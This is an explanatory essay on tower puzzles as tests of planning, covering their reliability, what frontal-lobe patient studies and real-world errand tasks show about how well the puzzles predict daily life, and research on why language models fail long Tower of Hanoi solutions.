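The explanation lies in how much people differ. An experimenter who wants to show that mismatched colour words slow people down would like everyone to slow by about the same amount, whereas a test meant to rank people needs them to differ. The table uses invented numbers for two tasks with the same average slowdown and measurement error.

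| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowing | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Real differences between people (standard deviation) | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Measurement error (standard deviation) | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average slowing divided by spread of scores | 4.5 | 2.2 |

For Task 1, the variance from real differences is 10², or 100, and the variance from error is 20², or 400, so reliability is 100 / 500, or 0.20. Because scores in Task 1 lie close together, the slowing is easier to detect, but the task is much worse for ranking people. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that tasks may have become popular in laboratories partly because people differ so little on them.

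Tower tests are less reliable when their problems are too easy, because a problem that nearly everyone solves does little to rank people. Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Students are similar in age and education, so a retest study of students will tend to find lower reliability than one of a mixed population.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains that measurement error makes group differences look smaller, so reliability matters for comparing groups, although some researchers have taken the paradox to mean that it doesn't. With a reliability of 0.5, a true difference of 1 standard deviation would appear as about 0.71. Despite considerable measurement error, the original London problems still separated healthy people from people with schizophrenia or with Parkinson's disease and mild cognitive impairment, by between 0.68 and 1.29 standard deviations depending on the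 scoring method.

Redesigning a task can make it more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that altered versions of some standard conflict tasks, including one that combined the Stroop with another task, each gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials.

### The Freiburg version

Christoph Kaller, Josef Unterrainer and colleagues tried to fix the Tower of London in a similar way. They analysed the structure of the possible problems and chose 32 that needed between four and seven moves. They later cut the set to 24, with eight problems each of four, five and six moves, and balanced it for search depth and for how clearly the goal shows the order in which to place the balls. The computer shows the minimum number of moves, tells people to plan before they start, and blocks illegal moves. Each problem has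 a one-minute limit, as in Shallice's test.

Unterrainer and colleagues gave this version to 7,703 adults aged 40 to 80 in and around Mainz, Germany. Five estimates of its reliability ranged from 0.715 to 0.757. Part of the improvement comes from having twice as many problems, since chance errors partly cancel out over a longer test. But by the standard formula, doubling a test's length would raise a consistency of 0.25 only to 0.40. If Humes and colleagues' figure is about right, the choice of problems must have helped as well.

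The large sample also lets clinicians compare a person with others of the same age, sex and education. A 45-year-old man who solves 12 of the 24 problems is at the 12th percentile among highly educated men his age, which counts as below average, but at the 27th percentile among less educated men, which is well within the normal range. These norms come from one region of Germany, and the researchers caution that they may not fit societies that differ in education and similar factors.

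The timing scores remained a problem. In Köstering and colleagues' study, the retest figures for thinking time and movement time were between 0.27 and 0.52, and they advised testers never to rely on times alone. Schumacher and colleagues used the data from the 179 young adults to test an alternative, the share of the total time that a person spends before the first move:

pre-planning index = thinking time / (thinking time + movement time) × 100.

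Someone who thinks for 12 seconds and then takes 8 seconds to move the balls has an index of 60. If practice makes both stages a quarter faster, the index stays at 60. The index's absolute agreement between sessions was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for thinking time and 0.45 for movement time. A person's thinking time would have to change by about 6.3 seconds, nearly half the average, before a tester could be 95% confident that the change was more than measurement error.

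The index was also lower in some patient groups than in healthy people. It averaged 42 in people who had had a stroke and 51 in their healthy matches. In people with Parkinson's disease or related syndromes, it averaged 42, compared with 53 in their matches. People with mild cognitive impairment did not differ significantly from their matches on the index, although they solved fewer problems. A lower index could come partly from slow hand movements, but the stroke and Parkinson's groups also spent less time thinking before they moved.

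In Owen's 1995 experiment, by contrast, people with Parkinson's disease took longer than healthy people to think about the hardest problems. Participants had to give an answer without moving anything, whereas people taking the Freiburg test can start making moves and plan the rest as they go. Whether Parkinson's patients seem to think for too long or not long enough may therefore depend on the version of the test.

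The one-minute limit is another open question, because a person who plans well but slowly can fail a problem by running out of time. Much of the evidence for the Freiburg version also comes from the group that developed it, and Kaller and Unterrainer receive a small share of its licence fees. The figures may still be right, but more independent studies would help.

Better reliability also doesn't show what the test measures. Debelak, Egle and colleagues noted in *Assessment of Planning Ability* (2016) that researchers still disagreed about whether the London task measures a single trait. In 270 people who took another published tower test, the time before the first move, the number of extra moves and the number of rule breaks behaved as three separate measures. Two testers could therefore give the same tower test, score it differently and disagree about who plans well.

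## Do tower scores predict planning in daily life?

The woman who could cook single dishes but could not organise a family meal was Wilder Penfield's sister. According to Leblanc's *Against the Current* (2019), she was 43 when Penfield operated on her in December 1928, though Unterrainer and Owen call her young. He removed a tumour and most of her right frontal lobe. She left hospital with no neurological deficits, and in 1930 Penfield reported no mental ones either. He first said in 1932 that she had not run her household to her own standard, because of "a lack of capacity for planned administration".

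Her case shows that people who know a patient well can notice a planning problem that a medical examination misses. The people who noticed hers knew how she used to run her home. The case is poor evidence about the frontal lobes, though, because the tumour had already spread into the other half of her brain and kept growing, and she died about two years after the operation.

Another of Penfield's patients seemed normal when examined and had no complaints, but his father reported having found every job the son had held since a head injury at 16. When the psychologist Donald Hebb tested six people after large frontal operations, their intelligence scores had risen or stayed within the normal range.

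### Errands that exposed the problem

In *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions*, Goel, Grafman and colleagues (1997) cite the case of E.V.R., a successful 35-year-old accountant who had a frontal tumour removed. After the operation he still scored above average on tests of intelligence and memory, but he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation, went bankrupt and lost several jobs. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he drove to each one to see how busy it was.

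Cases like his suggested that standard tests left something out. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tried to reproduce it with two new tasks. In one, the Six Elements task, a person has 15 minutes for six simple jobs: two sets each of dictating a route, doing arithmetic and naming pictures. There isn't time to finish everything, so the person has to do some of each, and they may not do the two sets of the same kind one after the other. The tester counts how many jobs the person tries, how long they spend on each and how often they break the rule.

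The Multiple Errands task takes place in a shopping street. The person has to buy a few ordinary items, be at a certain place at a certain time and find out several facts, such as the price of some vegetable. Rules limit what they may do, for instance by forbidding them to enter a shop except to buy something. A tester follows and records four kinds of error:

- inefficiencies, such as going back to a part of the street they have already visited;
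- broken rules;
- misunderstandings of what an errand required;
- errands left undone.

Shallice and Burgess gave both tasks to three people with head injuries that involved the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of other frontal lobe tests. Yet all three had severe difficulty with the new tasks, typically because they spent too long on one job. In the Six Elements task, an even split would give each job two and a half minutes, but nothing reminds the person to move on when that time is up.

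The researchers ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that these patients could form an intention but couldn't recall it later without a cue in front of them. A tower puzzle would rarely reveal this problem, since the goal usually stays in view and the unfinished board prompts the next move.

Three patients are enough to show that someone can pass standard tests and fail at errands, but too few to show how often this happens. Other researchers have since found similar trouble in more patients. Tranel, in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, gave the tasks to people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, whose difficulties are often obvious in daily life but hard to measure in a clinic. Goel, Gossai and colleagues' patients planned a trip badly, and they too had normal tower scores.

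### Planning a couple's finances

Watching people run errands shows little of what they are thinking. In a 1997 study, Goel and colleagues asked ten men with frontal lobe damage, eight of them wounded in the Vietnam War, and ten healthy people to plan aloud. They gave each participant the financial accounts of an imaginary young couple who wanted to stop overspending, buy a house within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35 years. There was no time limit, and the experimenter answered questions and offered to do the sums.

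The researchers split the recordings into single thoughts and classified each one by what the participant was doing. Sometimes participants were structuring the problem, for instance by working out what the couple could reasonably spend on food. At other times they were proposing a first idea, refining an earlier one or settling its details.

| | Healthy people | Frontal patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of statements | 702 | 438 |
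| Share spent structuring the problem | 30% | 42% |
| Share spent on first ideas | 22% | 26% |
| Share spent refining ideas | 19% | 14% |
| Share spent on details | 18% | 7% |
| Goals actively pursued | At least 95% | 58% |
| People who considered raising the couple's income | 90% | 50% |

In their individual statements, the patients added, evaluated and elaborated ideas in about the same proportions as the healthy people. The differences appeared over minutes, in how the two groups divided their effort and when they stopped. One patient, trying to save the couple's whole housing budget, mentioned a place that sold cheap tents, rejected the idea, and then said he had no others.

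The patients gave the distant goals less and less attention, while the healthy people divided theirs evenly among the house, college and retirement. The evidence for this difference was borderline (p = 0.06). Shallice and Burgess's explanation doesn't fit well here, because the four goals stayed in front of the patients and the experimenter prompted them about each one. The patients also didn't seem tired or short of time. They talked at a steady pace and finished on average 11 minutes before the healthy people, believing that their plans were complete.

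Goel and colleagues concluded that no single planning deficit explained all of these results. They instead suggested four well-known frontal lobe problems: trouble recalling how events usually unfold, applying past experience to a new case, switching to a different view of a problem, and judging when a plan is good enough.

The study has two weaknesses. It included no patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, so the pattern may not be specific to frontal damage. Also, when the researchers divided the patients by intelligence score, the five with higher scores spent no more of their effort on structuring the problem than healthy people did. Most of the other differences remained but were no longer statistically significant with five people in each group.

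The study also can't show whether tower scores predict financial planning. The researchers divided the patients again by their results on the Tower of Hanoi and a card-sorting test, but four of the five high scorers were also in the high-intelligence group, so the two divisions were nearly the same.

Goel and Grafman (2000) found a similar pattern in one patient, an experienced architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex. They asked him to redesign a laboratory and compared him with another architect. The patient still had his professional knowledge and used it skilfully to analyse the problem. But he didn't begin designing until about two-thirds of the way through the session, and then produced three separate fragments that he never developed. One patient can't establish a general rule, but his case suggests that a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this kind of failure.

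### What a tower leaves out

Goel and colleagues call a problem well-structured if it specifies the starting state, the goal and the possible actions, and ill-structured if it leaves some of this out. Their example of an ill-structured problem is the instruction to design a toy aeroplane, which doesn't specify the material, size or method, or whether the plane should fly.

| | Tower puzzle | The couple's finances |
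|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fully visible | Partly given, and the solver has to ask about or assume the rest |
| Goal | One exact arrangement | Four aims that many different plans could meet |
| Possible actions | A short list of legal moves | Anything the couple might do, including taking a second job |
| Feedback | The board changes after every move | None for years, so the solver has to imagine the results |
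| End | The pieces match the goal | The solver decides that the plan is good enough |

Real plans also have constraints that can sometimes be changed, unlike the rules of a tower puzzle. Someone who puts a large disk on a small one is no longer doing the Tower of Hanoi, but an architect who persuades a client to renovate their old house instead of building a new one is still doing architecture. Half of the frontal patients treated the couple's income as if it were as fixed as a rule of the puzzle.

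A person who plans well once someone else has set out the problem may therefore do well on tower tests but badly at home. Someone who fails a tower test may still manage daily life well as long as nothing unusual happens, because much of it is routine, and in Norman and Shallice's theory routine actions need little supervisory attention.

### How well do executive tests predict everyday problems?

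Single cases can't show how often test results and daily life disagree. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (1998), in *The ecological validity of tests of executive function*, compared 92 neurological patients with 216 other people on ten measures from six executive tests. Ecological validity here means how well a test result predicts what a person does outside the test. Relatives or carers filled in a questionnaire about each patient's everyday problems.

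Every test significantly predicted at least some of the problems that carers reported, which supports the standard tests. But with 92 patients, even a correlation of about 0.21 would be significant, and it would account for only 4% of the differences between patients.

The everyday thinking problems also fell into three groups, which the researchers called inhibition, intentionality (roughly, forming plans and carrying them through) and executive memory. Different tests were related to different groups, so one test could predict impulsive behaviour fairly well without predicting unfinished plans.

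Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich reported weaker agreement in a 2013 review of 20 studies that compared executive tests with questionnaires about behaviour. Only 68 of the 286 correlations were statistically significant, and the median was 0.19. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of people in the lower half on the test would also be in the lower half on the questionnaire, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

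Unreliable scores explain part of the gap. If a test had a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.19 would imply a true one of about 0.30, still low. Toplak and colleagues suggested that a test measures how well people can perform when a tester sets the goal and keeps them on the task, while a questionnaire measures how they usually pursue their own goals. The observed correlations cover many executive tests, so the correlation for a tower test alone could be higher or lower.

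Questionnaires are also an imperfect standard. A carer may be exhausted, or may see the patient only at home, where other people do most of the organising.

### Starting from the situation

Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006), in *The case for the development and use of "ecologically valid" measures*, argued that psychologists should design tests by starting from everyday activities rather than from constructs such as inhibition. Many of the usual clinical tests, such as the Stroop and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, came from experiments based on ideas that researchers no longer favour. Researchers kept using them partly because they were trying to measure constructs and work out how these relate to one another. Burgess and colleagues doubted that this focus on constructs had been useful.

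They proposed starting instead from something people need to do, such as shopping for several things with limited time and money. The researcher would study what makes that activity difficult, build a task with the same demands, and then look for the mental processes involved. Their examples were the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tasks.

Burgess and colleagues wanted such tests to be representative, meaning that they closely match situations outside the clinic, and generalisable, meaning that their results apply to those situations. A clinician can much more easily explain to a family why trouble with a shopping trip matters than why trouble with coloured balls does. The approach also accounts for the setting, since the same person may cope in a quiet shop but fail in a crowded one.

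But a test can look realistic without predicting much. Running an errand on an unfamiliar street while a psychologist takes notes is still an unusual situation, so researchers have to check whether scores on this kind of test predict everyday planning, just as they would for a tower puzzle.

### The case for puzzles

Goel and colleagues are critical of puzzles but accept that researchers have good reasons for using them, because they are easier to standardise and measure and take less time. Their own study shows how much work the alternative takes. The 20 sessions lasted nearly an hour on average and produced about 11,400 statements, each of which an assistant had to classify by judgement. When Goel recoded a tenth of the material, his codes agreed with the assistants' 92% of the time. That is good agreement, but a tower tester can avoid such judgements by counting moves.

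A stronger argument for tower tests is that researchers can control them. They can compare two five-move problems that differ only in search depth, as McKinlay and colleagues did, and learn something about what makes planning hard for a particular group. When the test is a set of errands on a shopping street, the queue, the weather and the helpfulness of the staff change from one session to the next. A hospital that adapts the errands to its own building also creates a new test, so norms from the original may no longer apply.

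Realistic tasks also make task impurity worse. A poor result on the Multiple Errands task could come from bad planning, but also from poor eyesight, anxiety around strangers or never having done the shopping. The financial task also requires people to talk fluently and know something about mortgages.

A carefully designed set of tower problems can help show which features of a problem cause a group of patients to fail, but it can't show that one patient will be able to run a household. A bad result on the errands is a better reason than a bad tower score to expect trouble with similar errands, but it doesn't reveal the cause.

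A clinician can learn more by using both a tower test and the Six Elements test. If a patient solves five-move tower problems but spends the whole Six Elements session on arithmetic, the cause is probably not an inability to work out a sequence of steps. The clinician could repeat the Six Elements test with an alarm that sounds every two and a half minutes. If the patient then switches between jobs, the problem is probably remembering to switch, and an alarm might help at home too.

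## Why do language models fail the Tower of Hanoi?

A language model that gets a tower puzzle wrong may have chosen a bad plan, lost track of the disks, made a mistake while carrying out a good plan, or run out of room for its answer. Clinicians separate causes like these by changing the test, as with the alarm in the Six Elements task, and researchers have done much the same with models. They distinguish state tracking, or keeping a correct record of the current position after each move, from execution errors, or wrong steps in carrying out a correct plan.

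The argument over these failures began in June 2025 with a study by researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they give an answer. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time:

- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space;
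- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too;
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

### What the models had to write

The prompt gave the rules and a seven-move solution for three disks, and asked for a complete list of moves in the same format. The models had to write this list without a board to look at or a program to run. A simulator then played each move in order. To pass, an answer had to contain only legal moves and end with the disks on the third peg, but it didn't have to be the shortest solution.

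Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without the long working. They ran each puzzle 25 times per model and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write.)

On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Claude's reasoning version was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated from the charts that it solved less than 80% of puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight.

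Another result attracted as much attention as the collapse. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until about the size at which they began to fail. Beyond that size they wrote less, although they were mostly well below their token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

The researchers also added a solution method to the prompt, which for the Tower of Hanoi was a recursive procedure, essentially Simon's goal recursion. Co-author Iman Mirzadeh told Marcus that the model then only had to "follow the steps". Success rates still didn't improve, and the models collapsed at about the same number of disks.

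If the models had failed because they couldn't find a method, giving them the procedure should have helped. This result therefore suggests that they failed at execution or state tracking. Critics replied that the models had probably learned such a famous procedure in training, so the prompt added nothing new. If so, not knowing the method can't explain the failures.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the critics by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. This second test is weaker than it looks because the procedure they supplied tries moves in turn and backs up from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

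### Was there room for the answer?

In the best-known rebuttal, from the same month, Alex Lawsen argued that many of the failures reflected limits on answer length. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a large test built from automatically generated problems, estimates that a model needs about 12 tokens to write one Hanoi move. Multiplying that figure by the number of moves shows which puzzles could exceed those limits.

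| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,524 |
| 8 | 255 | 3,060 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 49,140 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 98,292 |

With 64,000 tokens, a model could write out the eight-disk solution about 20 times, so the limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks. The 12-disk solution fits only once. Since the prompt required models to write the full list of moves for every solution they considered while reasoning, they had no room to work out a 12-disk solution and then repeat it as the answer. A single list for 13 disks exceeds the limit.

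Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. They also noted that the errors came early. With eight disks, the first illegal move was typically around the 40th or 50th of 255 moves, and with ten disks it was around the 100th of 1,023.

A model might still cut its work short because the full answer would be long, even if it would fit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. It also wrote less per request on the towers it couldn't solve, so avoiding a long answer can't be the only reason it cut its work short.

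They also had two copies of the model take turns. This pair did worse and began to struggle with only four disks. In most runs, the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, which looks more like a failure of planning than of state tracking. The study used one model and ten runs per tower size, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

### Puzzles with no solution

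The critics were right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs of actors and agents. The original study also used larger groups with the same boat, so it marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped those problems. They replied that their main finding still held because the models had already mostly failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

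Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions and got very different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two, and it reliably took 100 pairs across when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The 100-pair result is less impressive as planning than it sounds, because a model that finds one routine can repeat it with hardly any further planning. With four seats in the boat, one pair can stay aboard, take a second pair across, and row back for the next. Every actor is always with their own agent, so every crossing is safe. Moving everyone takes 99 trips out and 98 back, or 197 in all.

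The result shows that a model can write nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so length alone didn't cause the failures. The structure of a puzzle can matter more than the number of moves, as it can for people solving Tower of London problems.

### A short program or a thousand moves

A third objection concerns what counts as a solution. A program of a few lines solves a tower of any height:

```
solve(n, start, goal, spare):
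    if n is 0, stop
    solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
    move disk n from start to goal
    solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites Lawsen's report that the same models that failed to list the moves could write a program that produced them. The program stays the same length however many disks there are.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. They also doubted that a model could write complex code if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps.

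The results in *BeyondBench* count against that last point. On its ten hardest kinds of problem, which include the Tower of Hanoi and Sudoku, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 50.3% without tools and 67.2% when it could write and run code. The much smaller GPT-5-nano rose from 22.3% to 48.7%. These averages don't separate out the Tower of Hanoi, but they suggest a model can be considerably better at writing a procedure than at carrying it out in text.

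Lawsen's rebuttal is therefore only partly right. The output limit affects the tallest towers, but it doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks. The programs show that the models could produce a correct method, perhaps from memory, but not why the models failed to follow it.

Marcus thought the Apple results made it very unlikely that models like Claude or o3 would lead to human-level general intelligence. He acknowledged that many people also fail with eight disks, which weakens the argument. He answered that people built computers precisely to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that poor memory can explain people's failures but not those of models with gigabytes of memory. The point about memory is doubtful, because a computer's storage capacity doesn't determine how accurately a language model tracks the disks' positions through thousands of words of its own text. People who take a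 tower test can also usually see the board, while these models had to write hundreds of moves without one.

### How small errors add up

A solver can be very accurate on each move and still fail a tall tower. If it gets each move right with probability p, the chance of getting L moves right in a row is

P(perfect run) = p^L.

The table applies this to the shortest solutions at three levels of accuracy.

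| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

With ten disks, cutting the error rate from one move in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the chance of success from 36% to 90%. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the more accurate solver had an ability the other lacked.

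In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give the same formula, but it weakens one of their arguments. They tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle and found that success often dropped by more than 50% past a certain size. They proposed that step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while reliance on learned patterns should cause a sudden collapse. But a solver that follows a perfect method with 99.9% accuracy per move would also fall from 88% success at seven disks to 2% at twelve. A steep drop on the Tower of Hanoi therefore doesn't show whether a model was reasoning step by step or relying on learned patterns.

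The formula assumes that a mistake on one move doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on the next, and that a solver can't recover from a mistake. The Apple test was slightly more forgiving, because a model could make a legal but unhelpful move and correct it later. A reasoning model can also fix mistakes in its working before it answers.

Adding a disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so under these assumptions it roughly squares the chance of success. In the Apple tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Squaring that gives about 3% for nine disks, which is roughly consistent with the near-total failure that Shojaee and colleagues observed.

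Compounding errors alone can't explain Claude's results. If Claude solved, say, 75% of the seven-disk puzzles, it should have solved about 56% of the eight-disk ones at the same error rate per move, but it solved almost none. A 75% success rate over 127 moves implies about one error in 440 moves, while with eight disks the first error typically came within about 50 moves. Claude's error rate per move must therefore have risen sharply when the tower grew by one disk.

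Random errors don't seem to explain the collapse either. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and some critics suspected that a long list of moves failed because it had more chances for a random error. When Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse and solved no eight-disk puzzles. Without randomness, a model tends to give the same answer every time, so a mistake in that answer makes every run fail.

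### Wrong moves and wrong positions

A list of moves doesn't always show what kind of error a model made. If a model tries to move disk 3 while disk 1 is on top of it, the model may have picked the wrong move, or it may have lost track of where disk 1 was.

Pushkin and Abbé separated these two errors by asking models to write the new position after every move. They also put the best strategy in the prompt, so the models didn't have to discover it. They counted a wrong move as an error in choosing a move, and a right move followed by a wrong position as an error in state tracking.

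When OpenAI's o4-mini made errors on the Tower of Hanoi, it mostly chose the wrong move, whereas its errors on Checker Jumping were mostly in writing the new position after choosing the right move.

Many of the Checker Jumping errors came from the way the models had to write the board, as a row of letters with R for each red checker and B for each blue one. When a move added a checker to a long run of Rs, o4-mini often left one out, making the board too short. The later GPT-5.2 often added an extra B. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, so a missing one is easier to notice. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but didn't test it. If numbering worked, much of this apparent failure to track state would depend on the output format.

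The errors on the Tower of Hanoi are harder to classify. Pushkin and Abbé treat a wrong move as a failure to execute the strategy, since the prompt included it. But a solver who sees only a position from mid-solution may have to work back from the largest misplaced disk, which would count as planning in a person.

The researchers also found that models usually did better when each request contained only the current position and asked for one move than when they wrote the whole solution at once. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, another study of execution in which the researchers supplied the plan, offers a possible reason. It argues that models make more errors when the preceding text already contains their own mistakes. If so, errors aren't independent, and starting afresh at every move avoids the problem. Since the plan is the same either way,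 the difference in performance points to execution as the weak spot.

### A million moves

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further and solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. According to Pushkin and Abbé, the team used separate model calls for each step, discarded suspicious-looking answers, and kept asking until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes.

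Voting can make an unreliable solver extremely reliable. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

| Chance that one vote is right | Right answer wins with a lead of 2 | Right answer wins with a lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
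| 99% | 99.99% | 99.999999% |
| 92% | 99.2% | 99.994% |
| 45% | 40% | 31% |

A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If it instead answers each step repeatedly and accepts the first move to lead by four votes, its chance of a perfect run is about 99%.

The last row shows that voting makes things worse when a model is wrong more often than right on a step, because extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never rose above 8% on any step with up to 12 disks, so voting works well. On larger Checker Jumping puzzles, it got most steps right almost every time but failed on a few more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the puzzle itself can't be the only reason those steps were hard.

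Pushkin and Abbé found that a model could often get past a hard step if it started slightly earlier. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step of one Checker Jumping puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. Their method, LEAD, uses this finding when the votes on a single step disagree. The model predicts the next eight steps from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD combines the predictions.

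With 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles this way, while voting on single steps failed completely. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 on each side, which takes 323 moves. The improvement takes a lot of computation, since o4-mini used about seven million tokens per solution at 13 checkers.

These results are strong evidence that models had failed to finish tall towers because they were unreliable on individual steps, rather than because of any barrier to long solutions. They are weaker evidence about planning, because people chose how to split the task and when to vote, and Pushkin and Abbé also supplied the strategy.

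### Legal moves that lead nowhere

A sliding-tile puzzle gives more direct evidence about planning, although its most striking result may have another explanation. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 versions of the 8-puzzle, in which the solver slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. No solvable arrangement needs more than 31 moves, so every puzzle had a short solution. The models couldn't use code.

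GPT-5-Thinking did best. It solved 8% of the puzzles when the prompt gave only the rules, and 30% when the prompt also showed three examples of a step-by-step search. The researchers then gave it up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, continuing from the last valid position, and told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. This raised its success rate to 68%, but each solved puzzle took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens.

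The models often made illegal moves, which suggests poor state tracking. To remove that difficulty, Schepanowski and Ling gave them the current board, a list of legal moves and the previous move, asked for one move at a time, and had a program update the board. None of the models solved any of the puzzles. Every GPT-5-Thinking run ended because the model returned to an earlier position, while GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the limit of 50 moves.

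The researchers concluded that the models were weak at planning as well as state tracking. The aimless legal moves support this, and they resemble what happened when two copies of Gemini shared a Tower of Hanoi. But the setup also made planning harder. Each request showed only the current board and the last move, so a model couldn't tell whether it had been in a position before or pass a plan on to its next turn. It might work out a good route on one turn, then a different one on the next, and undo its own progress.

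GPT-5-Thinking solved some of the puzzles when it could write the whole solution in one answer, so an inability to plan can't be the only reason it scored zero when giving one move at a time. A fairer test would let the model keep a written plan and a record of the positions it had visited, while a program still checked the moves.

### Newer models

*BeyondBench* covers the widest range of models, with 101. Its Tower of Hanoi problems use random starting positions and changing peg labels, which makes a memorised list of moves much less useful. Srivastava and colleagues also left out any problem whose answer wouldn't fit within a model's output limit. Even so, most of the downloadable models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more.

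On a 127-move problem, reasoning models made their first error at around move 89, compared with move 23 for standard models. But when reasoning models tried to correct themselves, they introduced new errors 87.6% of the time. This suggests trouble with state tracking or execution, although the test doesn't separate the two as cleanly as *LEAD* does.

Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, both much newer than the models in the Apple study. Performance still fell steeply on larger puzzles when models had to write out complete solutions, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

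Those two models and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and AI companies have released stronger ones since. The collapse at seven or eight disks occurred in models from the first half of 2025 that worked without tools, so it is a poor guide to current models' abilities. For a model that can run the short recursive program, the tower's height matters only because a longer list of moves takes more time to print.

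## Can tests made for people be given to AI models?

A language model can take many of the tests that clinicians give to patients, but its scores may not mean the same thing. In *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* (2024), Loconte, Orrù and colleagues gave four models a set of Italian tests of frontal lobe functions. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4, scored within the normal human range on verbal reasoning, metaphors, inhibition and social judgement, but below the first percentile on the Tower of London. A clinician who saw those results in a patient might suspect a specific planning impairment, as Shallice did with his left frontal patients.

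### Towers and routes in words

Loconte and colleagues described the Tower of London positions in words because most of the models couldn't accept images. Each model had up to three attempts at each of 12 problems and earned more points for solving a problem in fewer attempts. Out of 36 possible points, GPT-4 got 8, GPT-3.5 got 7, Anthropic's Claude 2 got 2 and Meta's Llama 2 got none.

Most of the failures came from illegal moves. The researchers also asked the models where the balls were in a sample position. GPT-4 answered all five questions correctly and still failed the test, so the researchers doubted that poor spatial understanding explained its score. But the balls in the sample position didn't move, and a model that can read one position may still lose track of the balls after a few moves and then make illegal ones.

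Newer models did better. In *Analiza kognitivnih zmogljivosti LLM*, Žužek gave five models a text version of the test in April 2025, with seven problems that needed between two and seven moves. A solution counted only if it used the fewest possible moves. Grok 3 succeeded in 17 of its 21 attempts, DeepSeek V3 in 14, Qwen 235B in 13, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 9 and the small Mistral 12B in 7. None solved the seven-move problem, but a single problem isn't enough to show that length made it hard.

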